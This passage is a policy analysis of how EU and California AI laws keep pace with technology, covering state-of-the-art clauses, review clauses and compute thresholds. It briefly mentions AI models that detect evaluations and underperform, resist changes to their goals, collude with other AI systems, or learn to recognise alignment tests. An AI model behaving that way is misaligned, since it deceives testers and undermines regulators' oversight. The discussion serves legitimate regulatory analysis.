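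The rest of the chapter is less strict than that reading suggests. Many of its measures call only for "appropriate" action, which Samwald and colleagues define to include best practice, the state of the art, and anything beyond it. Under an introductory recital, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that relies on ordinary best practice can therefore argue that it complies, but it must be able to justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

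The chapter lists "misalignment with human intent" among the model tendencies that developers should consider as sources of risk, along with resistance to changes in the model's goals and collusion with other AI systems. It also calls for evaluations whose results represent the model's behaviour outside the test. Its definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. The chapter prescribes no particular alignment test, but a developer that kept using one its models could recognize as a test would have trouble defending it under these definitions.

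Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risk, and commits to keeping the framework "at least state-of-the-art". It must reassess the framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework no longer works, such as a serious incident with a similar model or a safeguard that has become less effective. The assessment covers whether the measures suit the firm's models, now and over the next 12 months, and whether the firm has followed them. The firm then updates the framework without undue delay, records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the new version.

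Suppose a developer released a model in June 2026, and in January 2027 a university publishes a sound new test for hidden misalignment. No other developer uses the test yet, so it is not best practice, but it may well be the state of the art. The developer's next scheduled assessment is in June 2027, five months after publication, and if the test belongs in the framework, the update should follow soon after. This is much faster than the ten years for power stations.

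But the developer first judges whether the test belongs there. The examples of grounds for an early reassessment include incidents and changes in the firm's models and safeguards, but not a better method published elsewhere. If the developer decides that the test is too immature, only the AI Office can challenge that decision, and it has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026. According to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission can now request information, evaluate models, demand risk reduction, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

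The chapter also requires more than the state of the art. Before release, a signatory must determine that the remaining systemic risks are acceptable, and if they are not, add safeguards and reassess. This partly avoids the weakness of the middle Kalkar standard, under which the best available method may not be good enough. However, each signatory sets the criteria for acceptable risk in its own framework.

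### Who wrote the Code, and who can change it

The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, universities and policy work to lead the drafting. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they write that the work took nine months and several rounds of comment from developers, civil society and other experts. Uuk counts nearly a thousand stakeholders who took part in drafting the Code as a whole. According to the law firm Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July 2025.

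An appendix to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) recommended ways to review and adapt the Code. In their closing statement, the drafters proposed regular reviews, such as every two years, that would be less thorough than the original nine-month process. They also wanted to allow emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases.

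The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) commits the Commission to reviewing the Code at least every two years and lists new technology, new risks and experience with the Act as reasons for an update. The first review is due by July 2027, two years after the Code's publication. The Commission will share any new text with the signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

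This arrangement gives the regulated firms a good deal of control. A tighter Code binds only the firms that sign it, and the drafters' emergency update cannot take effect immediately under a procedure that waits for signatures. Article 55 of the Act still applies to a firm that refuses to sign, but the firm can return to arguing about what the article means. The AI Office knows this and may soften a revision to keep the large developers as signatories. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

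The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, and the European Commission notes that the Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code. The Office could therefore announce that a particular test for misalignment is now part of the state of the art, or that an older one no longer is, without asking companies to sign the Code again. A firm could challenge guidance that added a wholly new obligation, but naming a method under an existing clause looks defensible.

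The Office would need people who can make that judgement. In July 2025 the drafters complained that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a technical foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 staff. A year later, Uuk said the whole Office had more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. If nobody at the Office follows the research closely, it will in practice have to rely on developers' reports of what the state of the art is.

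### A prohibition that depends on the state of the art

In July 2026 the EU applied the same idea to a ban, a much heavier consequence. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider may not market a system intended for this purpose. It also may not market a general image generator without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result.

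Under Recital 12, "adequate" safeguards must "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces. Providers must consider foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, short of significant technical modification, and correct failures that they observe or that users report. As filters improve, a system that was lawful one year could become unlawful the next unless its provider upgrades it.

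Under these two conditions, a provider cannot keep an outdated filter just because nobody has complained yet, nor can it excuse a system that keeps producing abusive images by pointing out that its filter is as good as anyone's. Legislators could use the same pair for alignment, but the second condition would be much harder to check. A tester can ask an image generator for prohibited pictures and count how many it produces, whereas hidden misalignment may not show up until the model is in a situation that no tester arranged. A recital only guides interpretation, so the courts will decide how much weight to give this one.

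### When the standards arrive late

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards as well as the Code. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. In 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline.

By July 2026, the European Parliament and Council had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They wrote in recital 2 that delayed standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The postponement did not affect systemic-risk models, whose duties have applied since August 2025 with the Code as a substitute for standards. But whenever firms depend on a document to know what the law requires, and the document is late, they have a strong case for delaying the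 law too.

The Code was ready after nine months because a small group of experts drafted it and could settle disputes. Standards bodies seek broad consensus, which takes longer and gives more influence to firms that can afford to send people to every meeting. Because alignment methods change every year or two, a code seems the better choice for now, even though it gives signatories less legal protection than a harmonised standard.

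### Outside verifiers and auditors in California

California's SB 53 requires each large developer only to describe how its published safety framework incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". In Kalkar terms, this is the weakest formula. In September 2026, the governor signed two more laws that bring in outsiders to examine AI systems.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models against requirements they set themselves, under plans that the attorney general could not modify, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm Pillsbury noted that certified developers would also have gained a defence against some civil claims. A later version would instead have had a state commission publish minimum standards and more advanced ones that reflected emerging best practice,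 according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The enacted law contains neither plan. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". The criteria apply to the verifiers, not the models. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use and, once designated, must send a yearly summary of them to the agency and the legislature. The agency must regularly revise its criteria to reflect new technology and emerging best practices, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

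No developer has to hire a verifier, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit under an identified standard is relevant to the case but "not conclusive". Verifiers could still influence the standard indirectly. If several of them adopted a new test for misalignment, their annual summaries would give courts and regulators public evidence that the test was practicable. But developers choose and pay their verifiers. Although the law forbids payment that depends on the result, a developer can still pick the verifier with the least demanding methods.

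The companion law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit compliance with state law. It requires them to register with the same agency from 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, according to the text CalMatters reproduces. This repeats the formula that the German judges thought slow, since a new alignment test would have to become widely recognised before auditors had to use it. Where no standard exists, the disclosure provisions are more useful. An auditor must file a description of its procedure and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid, and each audit report must list what the auditor could not assess and what access it lacked. AB 1405 also bars auditors from reviewing their own work, but it does not require developers to commission audits. Outside auditors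 in California can therefore check a developer against a standard but have no power to raise the standard in SB 53.

### Whether firms can know what the law requires

The main objection to state-of-the-art clauses is that they are unfair. A developer has to decide today how to test a model, and a regulator may decide two years later, perhaps after an accident, that a better test existed. Facing fines of up to 3% of turnover, the developer might waste money on every new method or, more likely, argue that none is mature enough to count.

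Defenders reply that codes and standards give certainty to firms that follow them, while still letting a firm with a better idea depart from them and explain why. The European Commission takes this approach to enforcement. It will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Other developers must show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code therefore becomes the point of comparison even for firms that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

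This reply works well for power stations, where an operator knows the permitted emissions as a number and has four years to meet them. It works less well for AI, because the Code repeats the phrase that its readers wanted explained. A signatory promises a state-of-the-art framework, but the definition of the state of the art specifies no method. Samwald and colleagues also state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory gains a more cooperative regulator and a clear list of procedures, but cannot be sure that its alignment tests are good enough.

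If the Code named three alignment tests and guaranteed that a developer who ran them had complied, developers would know exactly what to do, but most would do nothing further until the next revision. A state-of-the-art clause is meant to keep tightening the duty between revisions, and the guarantee would defeat that purpose.

A regulator can ease this conflict by setting time limits on the safe route. The AI Office could publish guidance listing the alignment tests it currently accepts. When it lists a better test, developers using the older one would stay protected for, say, another year. The Office would judge past decisions by what was known at the time. Signatories must already be able to give, on request, their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, so the records needed for this should exist. If models learned to recognise a listed test, protection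 for using it would have to end immediately.

Dated guidance would still leave some uncertainty, which is probably tolerable for the few large companies that build frontier models, since they employ many of the people who advance the state of the art. A small firm that has to guess what the forefront of alignment research requires is in a weaker position. The Code allows for simplified compliance by smaller companies, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. If the Act's compute threshold brings in many more, it becomes much harder to justify letting each provider interpret the state of the art for itself.

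## Review clauses

A review clause requires a named body to check by a set date whether a law's text has become outdated. A state-of-the-art clause can change what a law requires without changing its text, but sometimes the text itself needs to change. For instance, a compute threshold may start to cover dozens of small firms, or a duty to publish test results may need to become a duty to pass the tests.

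### Reviewing, proposing and deciding

A typical review clause sets a deadline or interval for the review, names the reviewer and lists the subjects the reviewer must examine. The reviewer gathers evidence, often through a public consultation, and reports to the legislature. The report may include a proposal to amend the law, which the legislature can then pass, rewrite or decline to act on.

Review clauses differ in what they require of the reviewer. A duty to review only requires the reviewer to report its findings. A duty to propose also requires it to recommend changes. A duty to decide gives the reviewer the power to change the rule and requires it either to do so or to formally refuse.

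| Duty | What the reviewer must produce | Example | Who can change the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To review | Findings | The yearly assessment under the EU AI Act | The legislature, with some exceptions |
| To propose | A recommendation on whether and how to change the law | California's yearly report on the definitions in SB 53 | The legislature |
| To decide | A new rule or a formal refusal | The five-yearly review of US air quality standards | The reviewer |

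Where the legislature has to act, the old rule continues until it does, which suits any firm that prefers the old rule.

### Article 112 of the AI Act

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to carry out several reviews. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. It sends its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas, whether more systems need transparency rules, and whether supervision should be stronger. It must also report on the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029, and every four years after that.

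Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, calls having so many separate reviews rare and "arguably, unprecedented" in EU digital law. But the yearly review covers only two lists, and neither includes the duties most relevant to alignment, which are those for systemic-risk models in Article 55. The first scheduled review that must cover Article 55 is the general report of 2029.

Article 112 also covers what should follow from a review. Under Article 112(10), the Commission "shall, if necessary" submit appropriate proposals. "Shall" normally creates a duty, but the Commission judges what is necessary, so it would be very hard to show that it had broken this one. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), a short companion to the longer article, claims that the Commission only "may" propose revisions in response to new technology or new risks, and calls the difference from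 "shall" decisive. It misquotes the verb but is largely right about the effect. The duty to assess the two lists each year has no "if necessary" condition.

Suppose independent researchers validate a test for hidden misalignment in January 2027, and the Commission concludes that no systemic-risk model should be released without passing it. The state-of-the-art wording in Article 55 might oblige developers to run the test, but making release depend on the result would probably require an amendment. If the Commission waited for its scheduled report in August 2029, and the amendment then took about a year, the new rule would begin around August 2030, about three and a half years after the validation. The Commission can propose legislation at any time, so it could act much sooner, but Article 112 would not require it to.

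### Schrepel's study of eight digital laws

Schrepel's longer article compares the AI Act with seven other EU laws adopted between 2022 and 2024. The other seven cover dominant online platforms, content moderation, data sharing (two laws), the resilience of financial firms' computer systems, semiconductors, and the security of digital products. The article examines each law against fourteen criteria in four groups.

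| Group | What the criteria ask |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Must regulators collect data on the law's effects? Do firms supply data in real time, and in a form that computers can process? |
| Triggers | Do defined indicators prompt a revision? Is there a timetable? Is the review mandatory? |
| Adaptation | Does change need full legislation? In which areas can the Commission act alone? Which parts can change, and can they become both stricter and more lenient? |
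| Learning | Does some body have the job of proposing changes? Who can start a revision? Must regulators consult the people affected and assess the impact? |

Nearly all of the eight laws require reviews, typically every three to five years. The semiconductor law must be reviewed every four years from 2026, while the first review of the law on the security of digital products is not due until 2030. One of the data laws requires only one review, due by 2028.

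The laws are weaker at specifying what should prompt a change. Only the AI Act and the semiconductor law define indicators for judging how well they work, and the semiconductor law uses its indicators for reporting rather than to trigger a revision. According to *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, the other six rely on phrases such as "where appropriate". About three quarters of the laws require some data collection, but only the content moderation law requires anything like real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms and search engines.

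In all eight, only the Commission can start a formal revision. National regulators may be the first to see that a rule is failing, but they can only advise. The AI Act is somewhat better because its AI Board, made up of member state representatives, can recommend changes to Annex III and Article 5, though the Commission does not have to follow its recommendations.

Schrepel also criticises the semiconductor and product security laws because their review clauses do not empower the Commission to propose amendments. This matters less than he suggests, because the Commission already has a general right to propose legislation. A clause about amendments would add very little unless it required the Commission to propose them.

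The study shows that EU legislators have been more willing to set review dates than to specify which findings would require action. It assesses what the laws provide for, and some of their first reviews were not yet due, so it cannot show whether the Commission carries out reviews on time or whether laws that meet more of the criteria change sooner when the evidence changes.

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission both add high-risk uses to Annex III and remove them. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* wrongly states that the Commission can only add them. Under Article 7(3), it can remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, provided that the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. The European Parliament and Council kept this power in the amendments of July 2026, which restated the Commission's delegated powers and listed Article 7(1), on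 additions, and Article 7(3) separately. The Commission can therefore act on the high-risk part of its yearly review by adding or removing uses without new legislation, although removals must meet the extra condition on protection. It has no such power over the prohibited practices.

Schrepel wants reviewers to have less discretion. At each review, they would have to propose specific changes or give reasons for keeping the rule as it is. He suggests reviewing technical annexes every year, operational provisions every three years and the core of a law every five years. Member states representing at least 35% of the EU's population could also petition for a review when they saw a law failing. For alignment, the duty to give reasons would be useful even if the rule stayed the same, because a regulator that kept an old test would have to explain why it still trusted the test, and outside researchers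 could check the explanation.

Schrepel accepts that constant revision would make it hard for firms to plan. He argues that legal certainty requires people to know their obligations precisely, but that rules can still change if firms can see in advance when and how. A published review date gives firms this notice, unlike a sudden reinterpretation of an old rule.

Some changes are too large to make without legislation. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A single general-purpose model could help with a medical diagnosis, write a poem or produce software, so it had no one purpose to sort by. Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. Schrepel argues that this worked only because the Act was still a draft, and that a law adopted a year or two earlier would have been stuck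 with the old design. Reviewers of an alignment duty could face a similar problem. If models kept learning while in use, for example, a duty to test them before release would miss much of what mattered, and updating the list of approved tests would not help.

### The bans of July 2026

In July 2026 the EU added the bans on abusive image generators to Article 5, one of the two lists that the Commission must review each year. In Recital 10 of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council recall that Article 112(1) keeps Article 5 under review. They justify the bans by developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such systems.

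A review clause therefore preceded a stricter rule, but it is hard to say that the clause caused the rule. The recital mentions the duty to review but cites no findings from an assessment. The next recital describes an "urgent need" for a ban because of the spread of "nudification" apps. Legislators might well have acted on that need without Article 112.

Even with the clause, the change had to go through the full legislative procedure. The Commission proposed a broader package of amendments in November 2025. The European Central Bank and two advisory committees gave their opinions, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. The process took about a year, even though the harm was plain and hardly anyone would defend the banned product in public. A stricter duty to test for hidden misalignment would have less obvious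 benefits and better-funded opponents.

Besides postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the same regulation weakened the requirement that companies ensure their staff know enough about AI. Companies now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The stated reason was the burden on smaller firms. Once legislators open a law for amendment, anyone with a complaint about it can ask for changes, so a proposal to tighten Article 55 could leave developers with weaker duties elsewhere.

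### California's yearly report on definitions

SB 53 contains a narrower review clause, section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code. It requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and then to recommend to the legislature "whether and how" to update three definitions (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

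| Term | Present definition | What an update should achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Cover models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained such a model or begun to | Cover developers who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Cover well-resourced frontier developers |

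All three concern the scope of the law. SB 53 does not instruct the department to consider whether developers should run better tests, submit stronger proof or face heavier consequences. It leaves the review of methods to the developers. Each large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year, update it "as appropriate", and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. If a better alignment test appears, the developer decides whether to adopt it, and the state's yearly report need not mention it.

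Even on scope, it is unclear whether the review will lead to a narrower or a broader law. The law firm Orrick expects rising investment to push more models over the threshold. Its *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly report as an answer to this "scope creep", which suggests that the report would recommend releasing firms from the law. By contrast, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that more efficient training could put dangerous models below the threshold, which would be a reason to lower it.

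The statute's goals fit Orrick's reading better. If "frontier model" must mean a model at the frontier, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances, even if the models left below it are as dangerous as the ones that prompted the law. In a finding reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

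The department must also take five factors into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to match a federal definition where this is consistent with the purposes of the California law
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
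- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do. But the last three factors favour a count of computing operations, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Nobody can be sure what a model can do, or whether it is misaligned, until it exists.

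### How the rulemaking power disappeared

California twice considered letting someone change these definitions without a new statute. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its definition of covered models by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Newsom objected to other features of the bill, such as its focus on the largest models. He insisted in his veto message that "adaptability is critical" and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

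SB 53 followed in 2025. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed that July would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that this power would have begun in 2027. Amendments in early September replaced it with the Department of Technology's report.

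The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among several made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it.

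The analysis does not identify who asked for the attorney general's power to be removed. There was also a reasonable argument against the power, since the attorney general would have both enforced the law and decided whom it covered. But giving the power to another agency could have addressed that concern. Over two years, a duty to decide became an optional power and then a duty to make recommendations. The last change was a concession to the bill's opponents.

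As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the legislature must now adopt any update itself. The one surviving rulemaking power lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws or guidance that developers can follow instead of SB 53's rules on reporting safety incidents, provided these are at least as strict. The office cannot use this power to demand more of developers than SB 53 does.

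The first report is due on 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish the comments with the commenters' names. Publishing them would let outsiders compare what developers asked for with what the department recommends. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the public register of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature, showed nothing filed in early August 2026 and listed due dates up to 2039.

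The department usually approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects, so it may have to rely heavily on these comments for its knowledge of frontier AI. Ordinary California bills take effect the January after they pass, so even if the department makes a good recommendation in January 2027 and the legislature takes it up at once, a new definition is unlikely to take effect before 1 January 2028.

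### A duty to decide: US air quality standards

The US Clean Air Act has a stronger review clause for its national air quality standards, which limit the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. At least every five years, the EPA must review the science behind each standard, with advice from a committee of outside scientists, and make whatever revisions are appropriate. The agency sets the standards itself, so a revision needs no vote in Congress.

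If the EPA misses the deadline, anyone affected can ask a federal court to order it to finish. In 1989, after environmental groups and several states sued over the standards for sulfur oxides, a federal appeals court held that a judge could not order the EPA to revise the standards, because this was a matter for the agency's judgement. But the agency did have to decide formally whether to revise them, and opponents could then challenge the decision.

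The EPA has still missed most of its deadlines. These are the years in which it completed decisions on three of the pollutants.

| Pollutant | Decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 |
| Particulates | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 |
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 |

The longest of the twelve intervals between these decisions was thirty years, and only two were shorter than five. One of those two (particulates, 2020 to 2024) was short because a new administration reopened its predecessor's decision. The 2020 ozone decision was less than three months late.

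The EPA left its 1978 air quality standard for lead unchanged for 30 years, although it studied new evidence in the 1980s. In 2004 an environmental group in Missouri, where a large lead smelter was operating, sued the agency for failing to complete its reviews. A federal court ruled for the group in 2005 and set a timetable. In October 2008 the EPA cut the permitted concentration from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre. Court orders or settlements also set the dates for its decisions on particulates in 1997 and 2012 and on ozone in 2015, and the EPA tightened the standards each time.

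A regulator with a duty to decide can also decide to change nothing. In 2020 the EPA reviewed its standards for ozone and particulates and kept both unchanged. Such a decision at least produces reasons that scientists and courts can examine, whereas a legislature can ignore a report without giving any.

An AI regulator could have a similar but narrower duty on a shorter cycle. Each year, it might have to decide whether to keep, replace or withdraw each alignment test on its list of accepted methods, and give reasons. Outsiders would need the right to sue, since developers content with an old test would not want to hurry the regulator. A court can easily tell that a deadline has passed, and it can order a decision without understanding the test. However, the lead case took more than four years from the lawsuit to the new standard, which is too slow for alignment tests. The right to sue would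 therefore work mainly as a threat to keep the regulator on schedule.

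## Delegated acts and the AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Act lets the European Commission change some non-essential parts of the law through delegated acts, without waiting for the legislature to amend it. The Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic-risk models this way, and governments, companies and scientists have been asking it to do so since early 2025.

### From draft to law

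Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU's legislators, the Parliament and the Council, give the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts. The law granting this power must define its objectives, content, scope and duration. The legislators may also reserve the right to revoke the power and to object to each act. They reserved both rights in Article 97 of the AI Act, and they restated most of that article in July 2026.

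Only the Commission can draft a delegated act. It must consult experts from each member state, who advise but do not vote, and it normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the final text, it notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and the act can take effect early if both say they will not object. Neither can amend the text, so legislators who dislike one number can block it only by rejecting the whole act.

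Rejecting a delegated act is hard. The treaty requires a majority of all members of Parliament, now 361 of 720, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting for the act. In July 2022, 278 members voted to block a delegated act that labelled some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable, but 353 votes were needed. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of the population, so they could not stop the Commission from lowering the compute threshold unless many other states joined them.

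A delegated act enters into force unless Parliament or the Council objects, but the old rule stays in place until the Commission adopts a new one.

The Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the term ends, or by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years, unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the term ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but this does not undo acts already in force.

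The procedure is quicker than ordinary legislation but takes longer than the three-month period suggests. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on content moderation, required the Commission to write a delegated act on researchers' access to platform data. The Commission first asked for evidence in the spring of 2023, published a draft in October 2024 and adopted the act in July 2025. The act took effect at the end of October 2025, a year after the draft and about two and a half years after the first consultation. At the same pace, a draft on the compute threshold published in mid-2027 would become law in mid-2028.

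### Which way the "state of the art" points

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

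The threshold therefore determines who has the burden of proof. The developer of a model above it must show that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, whereas the Commission must show that a model below it belongs in the tier. If the threshold were raised, the Commission could still keep models beneath the new line in the tier, but doing so would take much more work.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). Algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware are given as examples of developments that might make a change necessary. The provision does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

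Suppose the purpose is to cover every model that can do what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could do when legislators chose the number in late 2023. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold after t years should be

10²⁵ / gᵗ.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, then after two and a half years the Commission would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 15.6, from 10²⁵ to about 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, to keep it at the same level of capability.

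The purpose may instead be to cover only frontier models, which better fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing roughly four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a threshold that marked the frontier at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to rise to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two and a half years. The two readings of the phrase produce thresholds that differ by a factor of about 500.

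The threefold-a-year figure is uncertain. In 2024, Ho and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or slightly less than threefold a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

| Purpose of the threshold | Assumed change each year | Threshold after 2.5 years (FLOP) |
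| --- | --- | --- |
| Same capability as in 2023 | Computation needed falls 1.8-fold (halves every 14 months) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Same capability as in 2023 | Computation needed falls 3-fold | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| Same capability as in 2023 | Computation needed falls 5.3-fold (halves every 5 months) | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Frontier models only | Largest training runs grow 4-fold | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

Even the range in the table probably understates the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether a model can help with a cyberattack or deceive its testers. Their estimate also leaves out gains from later stages of training and from letting a model reason for longer when it answers. Training efficiency is also not direct evidence about misalignment, since nobody has measured how much computation it takes to produce a dangerously misaligned model. The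 Commission can be fairly confident that a constant-capability threshold should be lower than 10²⁵, but it would have only very rough evidence for choosing the number.

California's legislators tried both approaches within a few months. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of the vetoed bill SB 1047. The version that the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any other model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. This second test would have brought in smaller models as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly removed the test and limited the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. As computation became cheaper, this condition would have exempted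 large models. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost condition, so it could have narrowed the law but not extended it to cheap but dangerous models.

A threshold can also become useless because its unit of measurement becomes outdated. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped making sense, and the LawAI paper describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years. Article 51(3) offers some protection against this because it lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators as well as change the threshold.

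### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

France wanted the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). Germany took a similar view. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that July that both governments were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes a German proposal for new criteria for systemic-risk models and a one-year delay to the rules for high-risk systems.

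Some firms cared as much about the schedule for revising the threshold as about its value. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German digital industry association, called for a "regular cadence" for revising how the Commission assesses the threshold. It also recommended that, in the longer term, the Act classify models by their capabilities.

Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision and a mechanism for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, so they presumably wanted a process that was easier to use. Such a mechanism would make a low threshold less burdensome, because developers could have harmless models exempted. But it would depend on tests that can show a model is harmless, and current alignment tests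 cannot do this reliably.

The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider package of amendments to EU digital law. It had good reason to, since it could act alone on the threshold, and including it in the package would have let governments bargain over it.

In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report on an internal note. In the same note, the criteria for systemic risk had lower priority. If the Commission uses these criteria to designate individual models, the two tasks belong together, because a higher threshold would leave more models for the Commission to examine one by one, and it would need up-to-date criteria to do so.

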